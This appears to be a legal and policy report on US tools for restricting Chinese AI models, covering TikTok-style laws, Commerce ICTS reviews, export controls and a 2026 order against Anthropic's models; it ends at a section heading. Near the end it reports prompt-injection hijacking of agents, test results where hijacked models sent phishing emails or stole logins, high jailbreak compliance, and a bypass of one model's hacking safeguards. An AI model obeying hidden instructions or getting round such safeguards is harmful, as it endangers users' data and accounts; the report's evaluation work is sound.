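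The president can designate other companies under the 2024 law, but Congress designed the definition of a covered company for social media, so it may not fit Chinese AI. The table applies each element of the definition to DeepSeek's chatbot and to a copy of DeepSeek's weights that an American company runs on its own computers.

| Element | DeepSeek's chatbot | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| A website, or a desktop, mobile or immersive app | Fits | Does not fit: a file that other software loads |
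| The foreign company operates it | Fits | Does not fit: the American company does |
| Foreign adversary control | Fits: Chinese headquarters | Fits the developer, not the company running the copy |
| Accounts for generating, sharing and viewing content | Partly: sharing is the doubtful part | Does not fit |
| More than 1 million monthly users in two of the last three months | Almost certainly fits | No single operator to count users for |
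| Users can view content that other users generate | Doubtful | Does not fit |

Users worldwide appear to count toward the audience requirement, which makes it easier to meet. Congress specified users "within the land or maritime borders of the United States" elsewhere in the act but left those words out here.

The last row is the main obstacle to applying the act to a chatbot, because normally only the user sees the model's answers. A blogger who is not a lawyer made this point soon after DeepSeek's app became popular (pamannai, in *Can Deepseek Be Banned in the U.S*), and the statutory text supports it. Yet many chatbots let people publish a conversation as a link, and the act requires only that "1 or more users" be able to distribute content that others can view. The government could argue that a share button is enough. A developer could respond by removing the button, but TikTok could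 not have removed sharing because sharing videos was its whole business.

Read literally, the act would also let a president designate a Chinese firm because it runs a large social network, and so reach its AI chatbot. The requirements about accounts and shared content describe the company, which must operate *a* website or app with those features. The president then makes a finding about the company, and the act covers the applications it operates. Tencent, which owns WeChat and also develops AI models, would be an obvious candidate. The Congressional Research Service instead describes the features as ones that the designated app itself must have. That is the more natural view of what Congress wanted, but the wording favors the broader reading, and no court has ruled on the question.

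No such argument is necessary for ByteDance, because Congress named the company in the act. An app store that offered Americans ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao, would seem to break the law even if the president had made no decision about it. Trump's approval of the 2025 sale covers TikTok, Lemon8, CapCut and anything else the joint venture runs, but not products that ByteDance operates itself.

Model weights fall outside the 2024 act. The best argument for including them relies on the ban on distributing a covered app's source code, which Congress defined to include an application's "functional content". If DeepSeek's chatbot came under the act, the government might argue that the weights are part of that content, and that sites such as Hugging Face may not host them. But the ban applies to services that distribute or maintain an application DeepSeek operates, and someone who downloads the weights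 does not use that application. An American startup that sells its own app built on DeepSeek's API is also outside the act, because the startup operates the app.

A forced sale is also a poor fit for foreign AI models. A buyer could acquire DeepSeek's American chatbot business, but the rule against an operational relationship with the former owner would make it hard to keep getting new models from China, and a chatbot with an old model soon loses its users. A sale would accomplish nothing for published weights, because existing copies would remain outside the new owner's control.

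## Commerce Department reviews of foreign technology: Kaspersky, cars and drones

PAFACA applies only to websites and apps that a foreign-controlled company operates. The Commerce Department has a broader power that covers almost any foreign hardware, software or online service. It can use this power without Congress or the president naming a company, and has done so twice, against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky in 2024 and against Chinese and Russian car technology in 2025.

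### A standing system instead of one-off orders

The Commerce Department's power to review foreign technology comes from Executive Order 13873 of May 2019, in which Trump declared the emergency that he later used against TikTok and WeChat. Trump (2019) prohibited anyone under US jurisdiction from acquiring, importing, transferring, installing, dealing in or using certain information and communications technology or services (ICTS). The prohibition applies only when the Secretary of Commerce, after consulting nine other senior officials, finds that the technology has a link to a foreign adversary and poses a serious enough risk. The Secretary can make this finding about a single deal or a whole class of technology, and can allow a risky deal on conditions.

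The department did not issue working rules for these reviews until January 19, 2021, the day before Trump left office. The system was therefore not yet running in August 2020, when Trump used separate orders against TikTok and WeChat.

*Executive Order 14034* (Biden, 2021) revoked both of those orders, along with a January 2021 order on software from Chinese companies, and directed the department to judge apps under the 2019 order instead. It listed risk factors to consider, including whether an app's owners support a foreign adversary's military or intelligence services or could be coerced by the adversary, how sensitive the app's data is, what kind of people use it, and whether it lacks reliable outside audits. The Commerce Department (2023) added criteria for apps to its rules two years later.

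TikTok won before Judge Nichols partly because the government wanted to keep out propaganda, but Biden's criteria do not cover what an app shows its users. A ban based only on concerns about spying and sabotage has a better chance under Nichols's test, although he also treated some user data, such as videos and photos, as informational material.

### How a review works

The department issued its final rules in December 2024, and they took effect in February 2025. The full text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, under the title *ICTS Transaction Review Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024). The Secretary decides whether to open a review and cannot be required to do so.

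Commerce must first establish that the transaction is covered. The transaction must involve a person or property under US jurisdiction, and a foreign country or national must have an interest "of any nature whatsoever" in the property. The technology must also be on a list that includes networking equipment, data hosting, internet-connected apps, critical infrastructure and emerging technologies such as artificial intelligence.

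The Federal Register's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2024) explains why officials kept these terms broad. Importing includes sending software electronically, and "dealing in" a product includes receiving it free of charge. The 2021 rules covered some products only if they involved more than a million people or sales. Officials dropped that threshold because data about even a few people with access to government secrets could be very damaging. They also rejected a request to exclude information in the public domain.

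The technology must come from a person or company that a foreign adversary owns, controls or can direct. The 2021 rules named China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the Maduro government in Venezuela as adversaries. Any company headquartered in one of these countries meets the test. A company based elsewhere also meets it if people from those countries have the power to decide important matters for the company, even if they never use that power. PAFACA sets a 20 percent ownership threshold, but the ICTS rules set none, so a small stake with special voting rights could be enough.

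Commerce must also find an undue risk of sabotage to American technology or of catastrophic harm to critical infrastructure or the digital economy, or some other "unacceptable risk" to national security or Americans' safety. The last category is so broad that the procedure limits the department more than the definition does.

| Stage | What happens | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Commerce starts a review and can subpoena documents | None |
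| Assessment | Other agencies comment on whether the case meets the tests | 21 days |
| Initial determination | Commerce explains its findings and proposes a ban or conditions | 21 days' notice to other agencies |
| Response | The company disputes the findings or offers safeguards | 30 days, plus up to 30 more |
| Consultation | Commerce seeks the other agencies' agreement and may treat silence as consent | 14 days |
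| Final determination | Commerce prohibits the transaction, allows it, or allows it on conditions | 180 days after the initial determination, unless the Secretary extends it |

This procedure deals with one of the faults Nichols found in 2020, that Ross had ignored an obvious alternative to his prohibitions. Commerce now has to consider any safeguards a company offers and address its arguments in the final determination. A company still has no right to see the government's evidence, including sensitive but unclassified material, so it could challenge a ban on the grounds that succeeded for the wind-farm developer Ralls.

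Violations carry IEEPA's penalties. The 2024 rules also list the "end user" as a possible party to a transaction and forbid anyone from being a party to a prohibited transaction. As written, the rules could therefore let Commerce ban private use of a product.

### The Kaspersky ban

Kaspersky sells antivirus and other security software to more than 400 million users worldwide. The Justice Department referred the company to Commerce in August 2021. Commerce sent a subpoena in May 2022, served its initial determination in October 2023 and received Kaspersky's written reply in January 2024. Secretary Gina Raimondo signed the ban on June 14, 2024, nearly three years after the referral.

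The *Final Determination* (2024) from Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security makes three main findings. The first is that the Russian government has power over Kaspersky. A Russian firm, AO Kaspersky Lab, holds the rights to the software, and the founder and majority owner, Eugene Kaspersky, lives in Russia. Russian law obliges companies to help the security service, the FSB, and the company did not dispute that this law applied to it.

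The department also found that the software gives Kaspersky extensive access to customers' computers. Antivirus programs run in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where they can inspect every file. Kaspersky's optional cloud service collects suspicious files and details such as a device's location and the websites its user visits. One of the company's license agreements covers a lost-device feature that can turn on the camera.

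Commerce found that Kaspersky could install malicious code on selected machines or withhold the updates that protect them. It could also give Russian hackers a list of devices running software with a known weakness, so that they could carry out attacks.

Kaspersky replied that its staff in Russia could see only data that did not identify anyone and that it had safeguards against malicious code. Officials answered that the company's leaders could change internal policies at will and its engineers could build weaknesses into the source code. They rejected its proposed changes to American staffing and operations because the software would still come from Russia and employees there would still have access.

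Like the TikTok memorandum, the department's published findings concern what a hostile government could do. They include no case in which Russia used Kaspersky against an American customer, though the department kept its detailed reply to the company confidential. The evidence of capability is much stronger here, because a program in the kernel can do far more damage than a video app. There is also some evidence of actual cooperation. *Another Misstep in U.S.-China Tech Security Policy* (Sherman, 2026) cites a 2023 advisory in which US intelligence officials wrote that former Russian intelligence officers at Kaspersky were sharing data that identified clients.

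The ban took effect in two stages. From July 20, 2024, Kaspersky could not make new agreements with Americans for the prohibited products. From September 29, it could not send them updates or run its cloud service in the United States, and nobody could resell the software in the country, license it for resale or build it into other products.

Existing customers could legally keep the software. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Department Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software for U.S. Customers* (2024) states that they would "not face legal penalties" but would bear the security risks. The department's FAQ confirmed that they did not have to remove it, according to Fenwick's *BIS Prohibits Transactions With Kaspersky Lab in Its First Final ICTS Determination*, a law firm's summary. Sherman's statement that the measure effectively banned Americans from using Kaspersky is therefore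 right only about its practical result. But Raimondo warned that American companies could face civil and criminal penalties for some dealings with Kaspersky after the cut-off dates, as Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds Russian Cybersecurity Firm to Entity List, Issues ICTS Restrictions* (2024) reported.

Commerce did not need to act against users because antivirus software quickly loses its value without updates that identify new viruses. Cutting off the supplier was enough to make most people switch. The same method would work much less well against a program that runs for years without contact with its maker, such as a downloaded AI model.

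In a public statement, Kaspersky objected that the ban would force customers to give up the protection they preferred, and promised to keep defending its reputation and business against what it called unfair attacks.

### IEEPA's exceptions still apply

Commerce gets its ICTS powers from the president, who gets them from IEEPA. The exceptions for information and personal communication that defeated the TikTok ban therefore limit Commerce too, whatever its own rules cover. *Commerce Updates ICTS Regulations With New App Controls*, by the law firm Hughes Hubbard, pointed this out after the 2023 change and gave TikTok as an example of an app that would be hard to ban this way.

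Kaspersky was easier to ban because its customers did not use it to talk to one another or to publish anything. The ban closed no forum, so a challenger had little basis for a claim even under Beetlestone's test, which looks at effects. Under Nichols's test, the department could show that its aim was to prevent espionage and sabotage.

A challenger could still have pointed out that antivirus updates are partly information about new viruses, and that every customer gets much the same software, unlike the custom program in *Amirnazmi*. Commerce also exempted Kaspersky's threat reports, training and consulting where these were "purely informational or educational". The determination doesn't explain this exemption, but the wording closely follows IEEPA's exception, which suggests that officials saw the legal risk. A similar exemption would be harder to make in a ban on a foreign AI product, because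 the product's main output is text and images.

The case also bears on how much foreign interest in a product the government must show. Commerce relied partly on AO Kaspersky Lab's intellectual property rights in software that Americans had already installed. On that reasoning, a foreign developer that licenses its software would usually keep enough interest for IEEPA to apply, even after the customer has a copy. The reasoning does not settle whether IEEPA would apply if the developer gave up its rights.

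### Connected cars: a rule for a whole class

Commerce's other use of the power targeted a type of technology, "connected vehicles", which are cars that communicate with outside networks. It issued a rule on them in January 2025 because officials feared that China or Russia could use them to collect data or interfere with them remotely. The rule covers vehicles weighing up to 10,000 pounds.

The law firm Steptoe (2025) describes three prohibitions. Importers may not bring in hardware for a car's communications system from companies under Chinese or Russian control. Carmakers may not knowingly import or sell cars containing such companies' communications or automated-driving software. Carmakers under Chinese or Russian control may not sell connected cars in the United States with this kind of hardware or software, even if every component comes from elsewhere. The software restrictions start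 with model year 2027 and most of the hardware restrictions with model year 2030.

Commerce had to prove a case against one company in the Kaspersky review, but for cars it judged the risk once for the whole industry and left manufacturers to check their own suppliers. Manufacturers must certify their compliance at least once a year and keep their records for ten years. A manufacturer that can't comply may apply for an authorization, which the department can grant if security controls reduce the risk enough.

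The exemption for older code is especially relevant to software that passes from one developer to another. It covers components written before March 17, 2026, unless a company under a foreign adversary's control maintains or alters them after that date. An American carmaker can therefore keep using old Chinese code if it takes over the maintenance. For newer code, a single Chinese or Russian component makes the whole automated-driving package count as foreign.

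IEEPA's exceptions seem less likely to apply to this rule than to an app ban, because the rule regulates the machinery of a car. Shepardson reported for Reuters in January 2026 that the rule effectively bars nearly all Chinese cars and trucks from the American market.

### The retreat of 2025 and 2026

When Commerce banned Kaspersky, it said the action "will be the first of many", according to Morrison Foerster's *Commerce Issues First-Ever ICTS "Final Determination" Banning Kaspersky Cybersecurity Products*. In January 2025 the department turned to drones, asking the public how it should handle Chinese and Russian drone technology, including flight controls, mission-planning programs and AI software, according to Morrison Foerster's *Commerce Rings in New Year with Proposed Rulemaking on Drones* (2025). The Chinese company DJI makes more than half of the commercial drones sold in the United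 States.

The department sent a proposed drone rule to the White House on October 8, 2025 and withdrew it on January 8, 2026. A government official told Shepardson that the withdrawal appeared to be part of an effort to avoid antagonizing China before Trump's planned April meeting with Xi Jinping.

Other measures stalled too. A Reuters report from early 2026, published in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, cited unnamed sources who described several that the administration had put on hold:

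- a ban on China Telecom's American operations, and another on the US internet businesses of China Unicom and China Mobile
- restrictions on Chinese equipment for American data centers
- a ban on domestic sales of routers made by TP-Link, a California company that separated from a Chinese firm in 2024
- a ban on sales of Chinese electric trucks and buses

According to the same report, managers told the office's staff to "focus on Iran and Russia" after Trump and Xi agreed a trade truce in October 2025. In January 2026 the administration pushed out two of the office's senior officials, including its head, and chose Katelyn Christ, a political appointee who had worked there before, to lead it. The department said it was still using its powers against foreign technology.

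Diplomacy probably explains much, but not all, of this. Some of Reuters' sources blamed Commerce Undersecretary Jeffrey Kessler, who had delayed the measures for much of 2025, before the truce. The department also kept enforcing the car rule, which hurts Chinese manufacturers.

By August 2026 the office had imposed no new restrictions in Trump's second term, according to Law360's *How FCC Covered List Blitz Is Sidelining Commerce Dept* (2026). In mid-July, the car rule was still the only one for a particular technology in *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain*, as published in the eCFR, the government's unofficial online edition of the regulations. Trump had to suspend PAFACA publicly, but under the ICTS rules the Secretary can decline to act, so a company that one administration investigates may hear nothing more from the next.

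### The FCC's Covered List

While Commerce held back, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio and telecommunications, became much more active. It keeps a "Covered List" of equipment and services that national security agencies consider an unacceptable risk. Almost every device that emits radio signals needs FCC authorization before it can be sold in the United States, and the FCC does not authorize products on the list.

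The FCC once listed mainly individual Chinese companies, but it has recently added whole categories of products. It listed foreign-made drones and their critical components in December 2025, routers in March 2026, and power inverters and advanced robots in July 2026. These entries can cover products with no connection to an adversary country, so manufacturers elsewhere have to ask for exemptions. Listing affects only new products, so shops can keep selling drone models that the FCC authorized earlier, and owners can keep flying them.

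The FCC's legal position is less secure than Commerce's. The FCC is supposed to carry out security agencies' decisions, and the lawyers in Law360 doubt that its powers extend to its recent listings. They expect that successful lawsuits could shift the work back to Commerce.

The Covered List has a more basic weakness with software, because an antivirus program has no radio transmitter for the FCC to approve, and neither does an AI model downloaded to a computer. The FCC put Kaspersky on the list in March 2022, but the company kept selling to private customers for more than two years. *Growing Technology Supply Chain Risks*, a note on the ban by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that Commerce needed its ICTS power to deal with those commercial sales.

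## Export controls and sanctions applied to AI models

Export controls restrict what leaves the United States, while the FCC's Covered List and the Commerce Department's ICTS rules keep foreign products out of the American market. Cremean (2026) describes export controls as federal rules on the movement of goods, services, technology, information and money across borders. One reason for them is to stop adversaries from using American AI to build military and economic power. Even so, officials keep proposing them against foreign models. According to Tech Policy Press, some suggested export controls on Chinese open models in 2026 in retaliation for alleged distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another.

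### What the Entity List stops

The Entity List names foreign companies and other organizations to which nobody may send American goods, software or technology without a license. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also banned Kaspersky, keeps the list. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) calls it a "soft blacklist" because these licenses are hard to get. For most listed firms, the license requirement applies to everything under the department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR), including ordinary products that other firms in the same country can buy without a license.

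The Entity List does not freeze a company's money or forbid Americans to buy from it. An American who downloads a Chinese model sends nothing to the developer, so there is no export to restrict. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) also exclude published software and technology, so Americans may copy published weights and pass them on.

The distinction is harder to apply once the user and the developer start working together. An American company could buy a support contract from a listed firm, because the EAR control items rather than payments, so paying the firm is not an export. But support engineers usually need to see configuration files, error logs or the customer's own code, and sending unpublished code to a listed firm requires a license. The same problem arises with a developer's hosted service. Ordinary questions to a chatbot probably don't count as controlled technology,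 but unpublished code that a startup sends through the firm's API could.

Programmers who improve an open-weight model often offer their corrections to its original developer. The EAR should not apply to corrections they post in a public repository, because those are published, but they may need a license to email the same code privately to the developer's engineers, even though the developer gets the same help.

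### Zhipu: a listed firm whose models Americans still use

Adding a developer to the Entity List has little effect on the models it publishes. The Commerce Department listed Zhipu AI, a Beijing developer also known as Z.ai, in January 2025, saying its AI research helped modernize China's military. That July, Zhipu published the weights of GLM-4.5 under a license that lets anyone use, change and sell the model, and it has since released more GLM models. American companies can lawfully run them, and Cerebras, a California chip company, has sold access to a GLM model on its own machines.

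The listing can still hurt Zhipu by cutting it off from American chips and software, which may weaken or delay its later models. Some corporate lawyers may also tell staff to avoid a listed firm's products even where the law allows them. But the listing does not forbid the use of GLM in the United States, so that use is not a failure of enforcement.

### The DeepSeek listing that Washington held back

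The Trump administration has not taken even this limited step against DeepSeek. In 2025 an interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List, according to two people quoted anonymously in Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms*. In June 2026 the administration was still holding back the listings to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Stan notes that a listing normally follows the committee's approval. A senior State Department official had said in 2025 that DeepSeek supported China's military and intelligence operations, so doubts about the evidence probably don't explain the delay.

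Other firms benefited too. As of mid-July 2026, the department had added no one to the list since October 2025, the month of the trade truce with China. S&P Global (2026), citing the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research center, reported that this was the longest gap since 2008.

If the department did list DeepSeek, Americans could still use its published models, as they do Zhipu's. The company would lose access to American supplies, but separate rules already restrict sales of the most advanced chips to China. DeepSeek might still be able to rent computing power. BIS issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives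 passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to such use.

### Blocking sanctions and their exceptions

Treasury sanctions would restrict DeepSeek much more than a listing. When OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, blocks a foreign company, it freezes the company's property in the United States and forbids Americans nearly all dealings with it. The ban extends to services, as advocates challenging the International Criminal Court sanctions noted in their *Amended Complaint* (2025).

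A similar order against DeepSeek would stop Americans from paying for its API and stop app stores and cloud companies from serving it. Hugging Face might have to close DeepSeek's account, since hosting is a service to the company. The order would be harder to apply to a copy of the weights uploaded by someone else, because the site would then be serving that person rather than DeepSeek.

OFAC usually bases such sanctions on IEEPA, so the exceptions that defeated the TikTok ban would apply. In *Government's Reply In Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the government itself defended the International Criminal Court sanctions partly by citing the exception for informational materials, along with Treasury guidance that OFAC would not enforce the sanctions against activity that the First Amendment protects. In a case about published weights, the government could still argue that the weights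 are working software and not information, but its opponents would quote these assurances.

The Treasury has already lost one case about published code. In 2022 it sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency payments come from, including the programs that run it. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi held that some of these programs were not property, because nobody could own them or control who used them. A foreign developer likewise can't control who uses a model's weights once people have downloaded them, but it usually keeps the copyright, which is the kind of foreign interest that Commerce relied on against Kaspersky.

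### The order against Anthropic

The government did cut off access to AI models without warning in June 2026, but the models were American. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, requiring a license before it could export Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any country or give any foreign national access to them. Anthropic had released both models only days earlier. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and foreigners in the United States, except permanent residents.

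Lutnick restricted only foreigners' access to the two models, but Anthropic had no quick way to tell which users were foreign. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, and within hours Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to the recall of a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

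In a letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Mythos 5 can find security flaws in software, and Fable 5 is the public version, with safeguards against its use for hacking. Another company, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around those safeguards. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the method made a cyber weapon usable. Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

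Some observers suspected that the government was singling out Anthropic. The Defense Department had labeled the company a "supply chain risk" in February, after it refused to drop contract terms limiting the use of Claude in domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found the label an unconstitutional abuse of power, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). Allies of the administration denied any connection between the dispute and the June order.

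### The legal basis for the order

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a license for a particular kind of export. It takes effect at once, without a public proposal or comments. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says the department has often used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific Chinese customers, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that the letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. The State, Defense and Energy departments do review ordinary export license applications.

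The letter cited section 744.22 of the EAR, which allows the department to require a license when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. That provision fits the concern Lutnick described, but he restricted every foreign national, including those from allied countries. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the choice of section 744.22 odd and notes that the letter did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible.

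Lutnick also cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which underlies the EAR and allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. On June 18, four House members, two from each party, asked him whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that they understood the act to require. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capabilities and remained unrestricted.

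Export controls have a practical limit with open-weight models. Anthropic could comply within hours because it controlled every copy its customers used. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose that control once they publish the weights. He argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

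### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Even a valid license requirement applies only to exports. Under the EAR, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". The order therefore depended on whether Anthropic released controlled technology or source code when it answered a foreign user's question.

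Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) separates three things that the government might control: the model's weights, its answers and access to the running model. The weights fit the law best because they are the technology itself. But they never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would affect only the company's foreign employees. An answer could count as technology if it contained information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as equipment for cyberattacks. This would not easily justify a complete ban, since most answers have nothing to do with hacking, and Mayer Brown notes that the letter identified no controlled item.

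The order covered access itself, which has the weakest legal support. BIS had explained in a 2016 rule that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is potential access to it. Its advisory opinions also put remote use of cloud software outside the export rules, and the House had passed a bill to bring such use under them. According to Tech Policy Press, the rules are hard to apply to hosted models because they assume that one party transfers an identifiable item to another, whereas anyone can call a hosted model at any time.

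The government could answer that distillation makes access equivalent to release, because a rival who collects enough of a model's answers can copy some of its abilities. Harvard Law Review is skeptical and compares distillation to reconstructing source code from object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes do this with much effort, yet the EAR exclude object code from deemed exports. The comparison is persuasive as a reading of the rules, but it doesn't settle whether distillation is dangerous enough for Congress to change them.

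Anthropic also had a possible defense in section 734.7 of the EAR, which excludes published software. The defense fits a hosted model poorly, because users receive answers, not the software. However, the government's theory that answering a prompt releases the model would have strengthened it. Under that theory, Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the general public, which looks much more like publication. The government could have replied that Anthropic's terms of use limit what customers may do with the answers.

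The defense is far simpler for open-weight models because the developer has published the weights. The Biden administration accepted this point in January 2025, when it excluded models with published weights from a rule placing the weights of certain advanced models under export control, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

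### A lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its legal software on Fable 5. On June 23 it sued the government in federal court in Washington, alleging "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It asked the court to cancel the order and halt enforcement in the meantime. Legion argued that Lutnick had exceeded ECRA, IEEPA and the APA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), and that IEEPA's informational-materials exception protected the model and its outputs.

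Legion could make this last argument even though Lutnick had not relied on IEEPA. Harvard Law Review describes the exception as a limit that the EAR lack, but ECRA bars the department from using the act to control exports that IEEPA's exceptions protect (50 U.S.C. 4813(b)). No court had decided whether an AI model qualifies for the exception.

The APA claim faced a more serious obstacle. The TikTok plaintiffs could use the APA against Commerce's 2020 prohibitions, but Congress exempted actions under ECRA from the APA's provisions on rulemaking and judicial review. Challengers can still bring constitutional claims or argue that officials plainly exceeded their powers, which is hard to prove. FedEx made that argument against rules that held it liable for unknowingly carrying controlled goods. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected it in *FedEx Corporation v. U.S. Department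 of Commerce* (2020), and the appeals court agreed in 2022. Legion arguably had a stronger case, since Lutnick had used a rule about military intelligence in certain countries to restrict foreigners everywhere.

The government lifted the controls in two steps before any judge ruled. On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. He kept the restrictions on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30, eighteen days after the original letter, he withdrew the controls on both models. He wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the models' "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reported.

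Legion then dropped its suit, leaving the question it raised unanswered. Diana Shutzer, one of its lawyers, said the case had been about "whether a federal agency can shut off commercial AI infrastructure without warning", according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a note from her firm, Spencer Fane.

The department therefore kept its broad reading of the law without having to defend it. At the July hearing, Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". He was speaking about developers who might ignore the voluntary process Trump had ordered in June for showing new models to the government before release. On June 26, another American developer had limited the release of new models to a small group of partners at the government's request.

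This pressure works on companies with staff, servers and customers in the United States. Even if answering a prompt counts as an export, DeepSeek's answers to Americans would be exports from China, which US export rules do not restrict. An American cloud company that ran DeepSeek's weights for foreign customers would be a more plausible target, but it could rely on the exclusion for published software. A successful order against that company would cut off only its foreign customers, and Americans could still use the same model.

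## The security case against Chinese AI models and the replies

Officials who want to restrict Chinese AI models cite several threats, most of which depend on how Americans use the model. The last column of the table also covers American cloud companies that run a Chinese model for their customers.

| Threat | The developer's own app or API | Weights on American servers |
|---|---|---|
| Data reaching China | Every request goes to the developer | Avoidable |
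| Slanted answers | The developer can change them at any time | Fixed at download, and users can retrain the model |
| Insecure code or hidden triggers | Possible | Possible |
| Help with hacking | The developer can refuse requests or close accounts | Users can strip out the safeguards |
| Commercial dependence | The developer can raise prices or withdraw the service | Old copies keep working, but new versions may stop |
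| Copying from American models | Happens during training, so the form makes no difference | Same |

### The House investigation

Two House committees made the fullest public case against Chinese AI models in a 50-page report on November 20, 2026. Their Republican chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, had begun the investigation in April with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and added DoorDash in July. The committees asked where the models came from, how developers had trained them, and whether American companies had to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026).

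All three companies supplied documents and briefed committee staff. The committees also received classified briefings, consulted American AI developers and cybersecurity executives, and held closed-door meetings with agencies, industry and academics. Some of the evidence is in a classified annex, so outsiders cannot check it. The chairmen described the three companies as "illustrative, not exhaustive", and it is hard to tell from these cases how common such use is.

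Chinese models can be deeply embedded in American products. Airbnb's assistant, built on Qwen, handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another Qwen model summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a Moonshot model and sold it under its own name. The public learned this only when an independent developer identified the Moonshot model.

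The chairmen reached five findings:

- American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and much of that use is hard to track. The models accounted for 41 percent of downloads on the leading site over the previous year.
- Companies choose them for their price, flexibility and near-frontier performance. In the ranking the committees consulted, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.
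- Much of China's apparent progress comes from abilities extracted from American models, and American firms sell Chinese developers some of their training data.
- Beijing promotes open weights to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology, and developers have started to charge for it.
- The risks are growing as the models improve, and ordinary tests may miss some of them.

The chairmen's 12 recommendations begin with an American program to build open-weight models. They also want systematic government testing of Chinese models, a standard for recording a model's origin, and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models in a product. Their proposed ban on Chinese models in federal systems and contract work would allow narrow waivers, Bot Mutiny reports. They did not call for a general ban on private use.

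### Data sent to China

The evidence on data is strongest for DeepSeek's own app. DeepSeek collects users' chat history, device details and typing patterns, and acknowledges sending the data to China, where the law requires companies to share data with the authorities. With TikTok, the government had to argue that staff in China might gain access to data held elsewhere. Researchers at the security firm Feroot also found code linking DeepSeek's login page to China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company, though nobody has confirmed how much data passed that way.

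None of this applies when a company runs the weights on its own machines, and the House committees accepted that running the models in the United States substantially reduces the risk. Procurement records the committees examined support the point. One Chinese military project specified models from four Chinese developers for a network with no outside connection, IANS reports.

Data can still leak from a model that is run locally, because companies increasingly let models act as agents that read email and use other software. An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in a message or document that it reads. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, tested models for this weakness in 2025 when it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks.

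Attackers were 12 times more likely to hijack the DeepSeek agents than the American ones, and the hijacked agents often sent phishing emails or stole login details in the test environment, according to GovCon Exec's *NIST Review*. The DeepSeek models also complied with 94 percent of malicious requests that used a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's refusals, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model, and another matched DeepSeek's performance at 35 percent lower cost. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

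Less than a year later, a different Chinese model resisted hijacking much better. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers tried 31 publicly known attacks on Zhipu's model in a simulated office, and none succeeded. The model also withstood tailored attacks longer than other open-weight models did, though not as long as the closed American models. Resistance to hijacking therefore varies with the developer and the version, which makes country of origin a poor guide to it.

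### Slanted answers and insecure code

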